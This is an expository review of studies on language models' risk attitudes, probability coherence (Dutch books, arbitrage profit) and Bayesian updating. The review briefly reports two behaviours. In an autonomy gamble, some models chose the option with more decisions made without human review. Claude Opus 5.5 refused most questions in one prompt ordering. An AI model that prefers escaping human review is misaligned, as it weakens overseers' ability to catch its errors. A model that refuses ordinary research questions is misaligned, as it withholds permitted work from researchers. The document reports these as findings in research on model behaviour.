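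They also tested four frontier models on 68 variations of the prompt, and changed the order and format of the options. GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly changed their answers, but Opus 5 was much less stable. Its certainty equivalent moved by 0.95 tokens when the order of the options was reversed, and by 1.46 when all the sure amounts were shown together instead of separately. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but its figures measure variation, so they show that Opus 5 was the least stable.

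Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more stable because they more often calculate expected values and act on them. The calculation gives the same answer whatever the wording of the question. Older models were closer to risk neutral when they saw the offers together or explained their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

The models' written explanations support a slightly different account. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, using two other models to classify the explanations. In six families, the newer model departed less often from the option with the higher expected value. But most of the older models usually calculated the expected values correctly, then let details of the scenario outweigh them. Newer models more often ignored the scenario, and in the GPT family the share of answers that did so rose from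 35% to 93%. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations may not reveal what caused the choices.

In some scenarios, a bad result would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank, and models avoided that risk however the researchers worded the question. But following a fixed rule such as "never risk closing the bridge" makes answers just as stable as calculating expected values does.

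### Consistent attitudes and coherent preferences

Mikaelson and colleagues call a model consistent if it has the same attitude to risk in different contexts. Expected utility theory doesn't require this, since a person can satisfy it while gambling freely with her own $10 and being careful with somebody else's savings.

One experiment offered models gambles that paid either 50% or 150% of an amount that ranged from $10 to $10 million. The prompt stated each gamble's expected value, so the models didn't have to calculate it. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the expected value to avoid the smallest gamble and about 15% to avoid the largest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share rose from 0% to about 8%.

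This pattern fits expected utility. An agent with square-root utility would give up 6.7% at every stake, and one with logarithmic utility would give up 13.4%, but the percentage would rise with the stake if the utility function curved more sharply at large sums. The pattern does make a model harder to predict from small bets, which is presumably why Mikaelson and colleagues count it as inconsistency.

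Some models' choices also depended on who would benefit. Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 9.10 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.98 when it chose for a person, and Kimi K3's fell from 9.60 to 7.76. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no such difference, and either pattern can be coherent.

Some choices that look risk averse may have little to do with risk. In one scenario, an AI system could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an equal chance of making 10 or 80. Opus 5 chose the 14, explaining that it didn't value independence for its own sake and that oversight catches its errors. If Opus 5 doesn't prefer more autonomy, it can coherently turn down the gamble despite its higher average.

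*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by relating a model's decisions to the level of risk that the model itself perceives, so a model that misjudges the facts doesn't automatically look reckless. For most of the models tested, perceived risk and decisions had a statistically reliable relationship within every domain. An agent that violates the independence axiom can be just as consistent, so this result doesn't establish that the models' choices fit expected utility.

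### Preferences or a familiar exercise

Calculating an expected value is one of the first exercises in a probability course, so a model may recognise the problem. That wouldn't make its choices incoherent, because an agent that always maximised expected dollars would satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory. But the model may not choose as coherently when the problem looks less familiar.

Every gamble in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* has even odds, so the results can't show how models treat the certainties and small probabilities that produce Allais's pattern. An agent that underweights a 50% chance would merely look risk averse.

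Maximising whatever number appears in the prompt can also lead to contradictions. Suppose a driver has to travel 60 kilometres. One road guarantees an average speed of 40 km/h, and the other gives an equal chance of 20 or 80 km/h. The second road has the higher expected speed, 50 km/h, but it also has the longer expected travel time. It takes either 3 hours or 45 minutes, an average of almost 1.9 hours, while the first takes 1.5 hours. A model that maximises expected speed when the prompt gives speeds, and minimises expected time when it gives times, will reverse its choice between the same two roads.

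Some models seem susceptible to this mistake. In the scenario about AI autonomy, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the expected number of unreviewed decisions and chose the option with the higher number, without evaluating whether more unreviewed decisions would be better.

Both models were nevertheless strongly risk averse when they had to invest a teachers' pension fund. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that models' training data probably contains a lot of specific advice about investing. If so, models may apply one lesson from training to abstract gambles and another to pensions. That would also help explain why Buchanan and Foster, who asked only about financial assets, found risk aversion in every model.

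Qwen3-4B is better evidence that competence with gambles doesn't extend to similar decisions. It chose between gambles almost exactly by expected value, but it would systematically sell objects for less than it would pay for them, which leaves it open to a money pump. It also asked for less compensation when it had to wait longer for a payment, although the larger Qwen3-8B didn't.

Recent models probably follow expected utility on simple numerical gambles, mostly by maximising expected value. It is much less clear whether they have utilities for things without an obvious number attached. Some new models may be hard to test even on simple gambles. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their analysis. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

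### Preferences and beliefs in earlier models

The recent move towards expected value reverses what Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found in older models. They asked twelve models 16 questions from psychology, six about preferences and ten about beliefs, and collected 100 answers to each question. None of the models was newer than GPT-4o and the Llama 3 generation.

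One preference question, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, has two halves. In the first, someone has received $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, she has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both halves, she chooses between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an equal chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first half and gamble in the second, so their choices depend on whether the question describes gains or losses.

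Bini and colleagues classified each answer as rational, human-like or other. On preference questions, larger and newer models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 mostly gave the typical human answer to one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. Haiku mostly gave the rational answer to its other three questions, while Opus mostly gave the rational answer to none.

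The trend was the opposite on belief questions, which covered errors such as neglecting base rates and expecting a run of bad luck to end. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten questions, the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most rational of the four leading models on these questions, but it was the least rational on preference questions, where it gave the typical human answer to five of the six.

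Bini and colleagues classify answers slightly too strictly. Someone who takes the gamble in both halves of Kahneman and Tversky's question is consistent, but they count this answer as "other" and only the cautious pair as rational. This probably matters little, because their four leading models gave few such answers. The evidence for separate effects of size and generation is also limited, because each family has only three models and GPT-4o serves as the smaller version of GPT-4 even though it is also newer.

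Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback made models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computation helped models answer probability questions correctly. Better imitation of human writing could alone explain the trend in preferences. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions would help separate these explanations.

GPT-5.6 is much closer to risk neutrality than GPT-4.1, so later training may have reversed the trend in preferences. But a model can be risk neutral about gains and still choose differently when the same amounts appear as losses, so the newer results don't show that models have stopped making the error Kahneman and Tversky described.

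Progress on belief questions is less surprising, because most of them have a correct answer that a model can learn. It is also less evidence of coherence than it seems, because a model could answer all ten questions correctly and still give a claim and its negation probabilities that don't sum to 1.

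## Whether stated probabilities fit together

A model that gives a claim a probability of 0.75 and its negation 0.30 is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees it a loss. Each probability is treated as the price, in dollars, at which the model will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A bettor sells the model both tickets for $1.05. Exactly one pays out, so the bettor pays the model $1 and keeps five cents.

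### De Finetti's theorem

Similar bets guarantee the bettor a profit whenever the probabilities of a claim and its negation don't sum to 1. If they sum to more than 1, the bettor sells both tickets, and if they sum to less, the bettor buys both. In 1937, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti extended the result to any finite set of events. He showed that nobody can make a Dutch book against a list of probabilities if and only if the list is coherent, meaning that some probability distribution over the possible outcomes would produce it.

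Coherent prices don't allow a Dutch book. If the prices come from a probability distribution, each ticket costs its expected payout under that distribution, so buying or selling any combination of tickets has an expected profit of zero. A combination that made money in every outcome would have a positive expected profit, so there can't be one. The converse, that every incoherent list of prices allows a Dutch book, is harder to prove in general, but the two-ticket example above proves it for a claim and its negation.

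Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure how incoherent a model's probabilities are, as Andrews had proposed in *Revealed Rationality*. Their measure, arbitrage profit, is the largest gain per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ the bettor's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

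arbitrage profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The bettor chooses stakes that maximize the profit in the worst outcome. Total stakes are limited because doubling every bet would otherwise double the profit.

In the opening example, the bettor stakes half a unit on each ticket and gains 0.025. Lowering both probabilities by the same amount, to 0.725 and 0.275, is the smallest correction that would make the model coherent. Arbitrage profit always equals the distance from the model's probabilities to the nearest coherent forecast, where distance means the largest change to any single probability.

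To see why, imagine an opponent who sets the probability of each outcome, and so chooses a coherent forecast, to keep the bettor's expected profit as low as possible. Against a given forecast, the bettor does best by staking everything on the event where the model's price differs most from the forecast, and the expected profit equals that gap. So the opponent picks the forecast that makes the largest gap as small as possible. By the minimax theorem from game theory, the bettor can guarantee the same expected profit without knowing the opponent's choice. A profit guaranteed against every forecast is also guaranteed in every outcome.

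In Andrews and Sarkar's own example, a model assigns probabilities to a stock's return on the next trading day, divided by the standard deviation of its recent returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a result between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two ranges make up the third, but their probabilities sum to 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of one on the wide range. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, leaving a profit of (0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3, or about 0.0111 per unit staked.

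The model probably made this error by counting the past days in each range and miscounting. The prompt listed the stock's returns on the previous 60 trading days, and the three probabilities equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The first two counts add up to 47, not 49.

### From GPT-3.5 to o1-mini

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on 380 questions about the future, with 1,220 wordings in total. They scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it scored above 0.2. The table gives the share of strong inconsistencies.

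| Check | Requirement | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A claim and its negation sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question leaves the answer unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts of running totals never fall over time, and forecasts of record times never rise | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

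GPT-4 was far more consistent on the first three checks. Repeating identical questions produced less than a fifth as many strong violations as paraphrasing them did, so random variation explains little of the inconsistency.

The Bayes' rule results are less informative than they appear in the table. There are only 51 sets of questions, and the two models differ by five sets. The scoring is also stricter than on the negation check, because the score is the square root of the gap between the two products. A gap of 0.05 therefore counts as a strong violation, whereas on the negation check the gap has to exceed 0.20.

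Fluri and colleagues then told the models to write the opposite question first and answer both together. GPT-4's strong violations of negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its violations on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Prompting a model for one kind of consistency therefore doesn't necessarily make it more coherent overall.

Even the superhuman chess engine Leela Chess Zero is sometimes inconsistent. Rotating or reflecting a position without pawns or castling can't change who is winning, but in about 6% of such positions it changed the engine's evaluation by more than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. When Fluri and colleagues let the engine search eight times as much, such failures became between 3 and 6.6 times rarer but didn't disappear.

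Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found a pattern in the errors. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. The models had to reply with a number only. For each pair, the researchers asked separately about A, about B and about combinations of the two, then checked identities such as

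P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

The models' answers deviated from zero by more when an identity added more terms than it subtracted. People's answers do the same.

Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation in which both people and models start from a prior centred on 50% and adjust it too little. Suppose a model reports 0.8θ + 0.1 for an underlying probability of θ. If its underlying probabilities for A, "B and not A" and "A or B" are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, it reports 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The first two minus the third should equal 0, but the reported values give 0.10. An identity that adds two terms and subtracts two would still come to 0, because the added 0.1s cancel. Their data don't rule out a rival explanation that random noise corrupts the judgment.

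A negation check can't detect this distortion. The same model would report 0.34 for A and 0.66 for not-A, which sum to exactly 1.

In both families, the larger model deviated less. The comparison between the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 isolates the effect of size better, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 belong to different generations. All four models are now old, and none reasoned before answering.

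*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) expanded the list to ten checks and applied them to newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. It counted answers as a failure if they were at least as exploitable as giving one party a 50% chance of winning the US presidency and the other 60%. On questions from forecasting websites, o1-mini failed 58% of negation checks, 56% of paraphrase checks, and 27% of checks where one event implied another.

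These rates look worse than GPT-4's in 2023, but the two studies set different thresholds. Paleka and colleagues also used a logarithmic measure of profit, which is much stricter near 0% and 100%. Under this measure, giving a claim a probability of 1% and its negation 96% counts as a failure, although the two add up to 97%.

They also compared consistency with accuracy, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes (lower is better). The check that best predicted accuracy was P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B). Arbitrage against this identity had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. For error rates on the MMLU exam benchmark, they were 0.55 and 0.38, so the conditional check predicted forecasting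 accuracy better than exam results did, at least for this small group of models.

Making a model more consistent did not reliably make its forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusts the answers until a bettor can no longer exploit them. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others. The correlation between consistency and accuracy may therefore exist because better models are both more consistent and better informed.

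### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar use a linear program to find the most profitable set of bets on all the events together. This detects any Dutch book, including one that involves events from several separate checks, which those checks can miss.

They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, making 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave a model the previous 60 daily returns but not the stock's name. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked each question in a new session, as if it came from a different user, and the model stated a probability to four decimal places.

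The 15 models were:

- OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.
- Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Mistral Small 3.2.

Of the study's 365,100 answers, 345,500 came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The researchers chose it for their detailed experiments partly because it had seemed unusually coherent in early trials. The other 14 models answered only the basic questions, once each.

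GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with a mean arbitrage profit of 0.002067. The profit reached 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and 0.01 on 6, while rounding can account for at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with a mean of 0.1994, so on average at least one of its 14 probabilities would have to move by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. A model that answered 50% to every question would not do much worse, scoring 0.25, because its probabilities for the four ranges would sum to 200%.

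The ranking doesn't follow generation or general capability, since GPT-OSS-120B beat Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer and far more capable. It doesn't follow size either, because Qwen3-235B-A22B has about twice as many parameters as GPT-OSS-120B. Reasoning before answering may explain part of the ranking, since GPT-OSS-120B does it and Mistral Small 3.2 doesn't, but the two models differ in many other ways. Andrews and Sarkar ran every model at its provider's default reasoning setting, so the ranking also reflects differences in those settings.

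More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between arbitrage profit and Brier score. Some of this correlation is automatic, because incoherence itself worsens a Brier score. Moving Mistral's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones would improve its score by at least 0.0028, whatever the stocks did. The scores of all 15 models span only 0.0191, from 0.1966 to 0.2157.

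Differences in how well models count could explain much of the rest. Next-day returns are very hard to predict, so a forecaster can do little better than report how often past returns fell in each range. A model that counts the 60 days correctly will be almost perfectly coherent and about as accurate as the task allows, while one that guesses will do worse on both. The correlation may then reflect how reliably models count and have little to do with their wider picture of the world. Counting would also help explain why GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five attempts for 95% of questions, despite a temperature of 1.

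### How the question changes the answer

GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities were less coherent when questions linked several events. Adding the 16 joint events for two stocks, such as both falling sharply on the same day, raised the mean profit by 0.00244. Some increase was inevitable because extra events give a bettor more options, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight events that differed only in how tightly the events were logically connected. In the tighter sets, for example, the probabilities of the four ways stock B could move while stock A fell slightly had to sum to the probability that A fell slightly. Profit was higher in the tighter sets, by 0.00097 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

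The prompt's wording affected coherence even when the events stayed the same. The model was more coherent when told how many past returns fell in each range. It was much less coherent when told to count them itself, start from the proportions and then apply its judgment, or when given a news headline about the company. These results fit the counting explanation, since supplying the counts prevents miscounts, while using judgment may lead the model to adjust each answer differently.

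Averaging up to five answers helped only slightly, because nearly all of them were identical. Asking about an event and its complement in the same prompt helped more, and asking about all 14 events at once reduced incoherence almost to the level of rounding error. So the model can produce coherent probabilities for these events when it sees them together, but fails when it has to reproduce the same forecast in separate sessions.

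The same result limits a theoretical argument by Asher and Bhar (2024). *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* proves that a model's probabilities for a sentence and its negation must sum to less than 1 if any other sentence has nonzero probability. This applies to the probability of producing those sentences as text, but a model can still write "0.4" for a claim and "0.6" for its negation.

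Andrews and Sarkar also added notes from an imaginary user. Most of these made the model significantly less coherent, even a remark that the user had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70%. Notes that the user felt optimistic or had a gut feeling of "around 70%" had the largest effects, and irrelevant details could raise arbitrage profit tenfold. A small bias is enough to cause such an increase. For example, if a note moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 70%, probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60 for a claim and its negation become 0.43 and 0.61. A bettor can then guarantee a profit of 0.02, about ten times the usual figure for GPT-OSS-120B.

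The note about the gut feeling may be relevant, however. In one session the user guesses 70% for the claim, and in another the user guesses 70% for its negation. A model that gives the user's opinion some weight has received different evidence each time, so coherence doesn't require its two answers to sum to 1. This reasoning doesn't apply to the mention of the phone battery.

Changing the language can also create a Dutch book. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tested three Qwen2.5 models and SmolLM3-3B, reading their credences from token probabilities. Within a single question format, the typical incoherence was negligible. But when the same proposition appeared as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English, a bettor's guaranteed profit per unit staked averaged 0.151 against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.021 against the 3-billion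 model and 0.064 against the 7-billion model. The largest model was consistent about capital cities but much less so about mountain heights and river lengths. This comparison was not in the study's original plan, so it needs replication.

Dragonevskiy also gives a reason why scale alone might not remove such differences. If 60% of Russian writers and 40% of English writers in the training data say that one river is longer than another, a model that predicts text perfectly will give that claim a probability of 0.6 in Russian and 0.4 in English. These probabilities match the proportions of writers, but anyone who can ask in both languages can exploit the difference. This applies most directly to base models, because post-training can reward a model for giving the same answer in every language.

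### Coherence from saying little

A model can avoid contradicting itself by rarely committing to an answer. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, gave small open models 204 sets of premises, each with a possible conclusion. In separate prompts, they asked whether the conclusion followed and whether its negation did. They defined commitment, c, as the sum of the model's probabilities of answering "yes" to the two questions, and the violation as max(0, c − 1). A model with c below 1 therefore has no violation, however badly it reasons.

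| Model | Mean commitment | Mean violation | Took a side | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.674 | 0.166 | 30.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.115 | 0.025 | 7.4% | 38.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.841 | 0.284 | 56.9% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.529 | 0.131 | 39.6% | 34.4% |

In each family, the larger model contradicted itself less, took a side less often and was slightly less accurate. Counting only the contradictions would suggest that coherence had improved with size. The Qwen models are the better comparison because the two Llama models come from different releases.

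Mohammad and Hasan describe this as abstention, but the models had to answer yes or no. Answering no to both questions is correct in the 62 of 204 cases where the premises settle nothing. In the other 142, exactly one answer should be yes, so a perfect reasoner would have a mean commitment of about 0.70. Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered no to both, which in those 142 cases is a mistake rather than caution. High commitment doesn't guarantee good reasoning either, since Qwen2.5-1.5B came close to 0.70 but was 40% accurate.

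If the questions were about truth, answering no to both a claim and its negation would be inconsistent, because they can't both be false. Suppose Qwen2.5-3B gave a claim and its negation probabilities that summed to 0.115. If bets that pay $1 when a statement is true were sold at those probabilities, a bettor could buy one on each statement for a total of 11.5 cents and be sure to collect $1. Arbitrage profit measures this inconsistency because it penalises totals below 1 as well as totals above 1.

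A coherence test that contains only claims and their negations doesn't catch a model that answers 50% to everything. Paleka and colleagues note that this model would also pass their paraphrase check and one of their checks on conditional probabilities. Questions with more than two possible answers, such as the one with four ranges of stock returns, help. But a model that always gave each range 25% would be coherent without having learned anything from the data.

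Extreme confidence can also hide incoherence. If a model assigns every claim either 0% or 100% and its negation the opposite, it passes the negation check even if it chose the answers at random. Dragonevskiy measured how extreme a model's probabilities were with 1 − H(p)/H(0.5), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This is 0 for a probability of 50% and 1 for 0% or 100%. Qwen2.5-7B scored close to 1 on almost every kind of question, although some questions concerned invented things that it couldn't know about. Its low incoherence may therefore partly reflect unwarranted certainty. Reading credences from token probabilities makes this more likely, as Wagner and Abend's argument implies.

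Researchers can check for both incoherence and inaccuracy by reporting the arbitrage profit alongside the Brier score on questions with known answers. Suppose one forecaster gives every true claim 0.80 and its negation 0.23, while another answers 50% to everything. A bettor can make an arbitrage profit of up to 0.015 per unit staked against the first and nothing against the second, but the first has the better Brier score, about 0.05 compared with 0.25. A forecaster who is certain and chooses at random scores about 0.5. Researchers should also compare the model with a forecaster that knows only how often each kind of event happens, since that forecaster's probabilities are coherent too. Almost nobody can beat it on next-day stock returns, so the comparison would be more informative on questions where knowledge makes a large difference.

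## Whether beliefs change as Bayes' theorem requires

A model's probabilities can fit together at one moment and still respond badly to evidence. Bayes' theorem fixes how far each piece of evidence should move them, and the calculation is easiest with odds. Dividing the theorem for one hypothesis, H₁, by the theorem for another, H₂, cancels the probability of the evidence and leaves

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

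The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The earlier forecaster gave rain a credence of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, and thought dark clouds three times as likely on rainy days as on dry ones. Seeing dark clouds moves her odds to 3 to 4, which is a credence of 3/7, or about 0.43, as before.

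Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

log new odds = log old odds + log likelihood ratio.

On this scale, the size of the correct change depends only on the evidence, not on the agent's prior belief. If the forecaster also reads a barometer, and its reading is twice as likely on rainy days as on dry ones whatever the clouds look like, she adds log 2. She reaches the same final belief if she reads the barometer before looking at the clouds. Researchers can also compare two hypotheses at a time, without listing every other possibility.

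### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, applied this to base models. They chose ten categories, such as novelists, and had GPT-4o write at least five classes, 20 pieces of evidence and three conversation histories for each. Among the novelists, Jane Austen is one class, a taste for "social observers" is one piece of evidence, and one history mentions a discussion of literary styles. They then read three probabilities from a model's tokens, using a fresh instance for each:

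1. The prior is the probability of "Jane Austen" after the history and the words "My favourite author is".
2. The likelihood is the probability of "social observers" after "I prefer reading", when the text has already named Austen as the favourite author.
3. The posterior is the probability of "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is", when the text has already mentioned the taste for social observers.

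They did the same for the other novelists and compared them in pairs. For classes c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, with every probability conditional on the history, the two quantities of interest are

Δexpected = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

Δobserved = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)].

Bayes' theorem requires the two quantities to be equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between them, calculated here across 6,460 combinations of class pair, evidence and history. Both quantities come from the model, so a model with false beliefs about novelists could still score 1.

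The table gives the smaller and the larger model that Imran and colleagues list for each of five families. The slope comes from a line fitted to the observed changes against the expected ones, and the last column gives the share of cases in which the observed and expected changes went in the same direction.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 | 64.4% and 67.9% |
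| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 | 63.7% and 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 | 70.4% and 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 | 73.8% and 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 | 74.3% and 75.8% |

Across all the models tested, the BCC had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of parameter count. Within each model family, the BCC rose with size, except between the two largest GPT-2 models. This is strong evidence that this kind of coherence rises with size among base models of up to about 15 billion parameters.

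The link with capability is less clear. The BCC correlated significantly with scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics (BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems). Its correlations with IFEval, which tests instruction following, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, were positive but not significant. The weak result for IFEval is unsurprising, because these are base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Larger models also tend to score better on benchmarks, and this sample is too small to separate the effect of capability from that of size. When Imran and colleagues followed four Pythia models through training, the BCC tended to rise, but again not significantly.

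A larger model may score higher because it knows more about novelists. If its likelihoods and posteriors both reflect the real link between Austen and social observation, each with some error, the two will agree better as the errors shrink. That is a real gain in coherence, but it may not extend to subjects the model knows little about. Researchers could check this by inventing novelists and describing them in the prompt.

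Even a perfect predictor of text might not score 1, because the test compares texts written in two different orders. Someone who has named Austen as her favourite author may not bother to add that she likes social observers, while someone who starts by describing her tastes may well go on to name Austen. A base model that predicted both kinds of text perfectly would then have likelihoods and posteriors that don't fit together as Bayes' theorem requires.

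### How far the beliefs move

The BCC is a correlation, so halving every update a model makes would not change it. The slope does reflect the size of the updates. It should be 1, and no model in the table reached 0.5.

The larger Llama model has a slope of 0.457. If it starts with even odds between two hypotheses and receives evidence four times as likely under the first, Bayes' theorem requires odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% probability for the first hypothesis. The model's log odds would typically move by 0.457 × log 4, which gives odds of about 1.9 to 1, or 65%.

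Part of the shortfall in the slope comes from scatter, because in an ordinary regression the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. For the larger Llama model, dividing the slope (0.457) by the correlation (0.739) gives a ratio of 0.62, so its updates were about 62% as spread out as they should have been. Larger models' updates correlated more strongly with the evidence, but their spread wasn't consistently closer to the correct amount. The ratio rose from 0.58 to 0.62 in the Llama family, but fell from 0.74 to 0.55 in GPT-2 and from 0.67 to 0.58 in Pythia.

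Imran and colleagues don't know why all the models updated too little, but they found that the slope was lower when the evidence was less probable text. Some of their evidence is several dozen words long, and its likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If each of 40 tokens is 5% more probable after "Jane Austen" than after "William Shakespeare", the likelihood ratio is about 7, even if no single word is strong evidence for either author. Some of the expected updates may therefore be too large, and a model that updated less may not have made much of an error.

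The direction of the updates was also unreliable. The larger Qwen model updated in the wrong direction in about a quarter of cases. However, the researchers deliberately included evidence that favours none of the classes. In those cases the expected change is close to zero, so its sign means little.

Assistants make similar errors when they state their probabilities. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared the posteriors that GPT-4o and Claude reported with those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. Both models' reported posteriors were consistently too low, though their errors were much smaller than people's. Ilanyan and Jain found in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* that Llama-3.1-70B, when playing poker, barely used an opponent's bets as evidence about her cards. That model is almost nine times the size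 of the larger Llama in the table.

*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that models systematically give older evidence less weight, by amounts that differ between models. Suppose a model starts at 50%, and one report favours a hypothesis by four to one while the next counts against it by four to one. The reports should cancel out and leave it at 50%. If the model halves the weight of the older report, it ends at 33%, or at 67% if the reports arrive in the opposite order. Discounting old evidence is sensible when the world may have changed, but it is a mistake if both reports concern a fixed fact.

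### Correlation against error

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Bayes' rule by comparing P(A given B) × P(B) with P(B given A) × P(A). The average violation fell only from 0.28 for GPT-3.5 to 0.25 for GPT-4.

One explanation is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". Imran and colleagues reply that the curse should have hurt their models too, because their test also depends on links in both directions. They suspect the cause was that Fluri and colleagues measured violations by the size of the error.

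To show the problem with such measures, they tried one, the average of (Δexpected − Δobserved)². A model that gave every possible token the same probability would always have an expected and an observed change of zero, so its error would be zero and it would look perfectly coherent despite having learned nothing. Raising the temperature, which flattens a model's probabilities, also affected this measure more than it affected the BCC.

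The score that Fluri and colleagues used, the square root of the gap between the two products, has a similar weakness, because it makes forecasters that give low probabilities look more coherent. Suppose P(A given B) is 0.2 and the other three probabilities are 0.1. The products are 0.02 and 0.01, which gives a score of 0.1 and passes. Products of 0.40 and 0.20 have the same ratio, but their score is about 0.45, a strong violation. Neither paper establishes that GPT-4 gave higher or more confident probabilities than GPT-3.5, so it remains a conjecture that this weakness affected the comparison between them.

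A simpler explanation is that 51 sets of questions were too few. When Fluri and colleagues told the models to consider the opposite of each question, the rate of strong violations of Bayes' rule fell from 68.6% to 51.0% for GPT-3.5 and rose from 58.8% to 68.6% for GPT-4, so GPT-4 became the worse of the two. A test whose results change this much with an instruction unrelated to Bayes' rule can't detect a modest trend. The two studies also tested quite different systems, since Fluri and colleagues asked chatbots to reason and then state a forecast, while Imran and colleagues read token probabilities from small base models.

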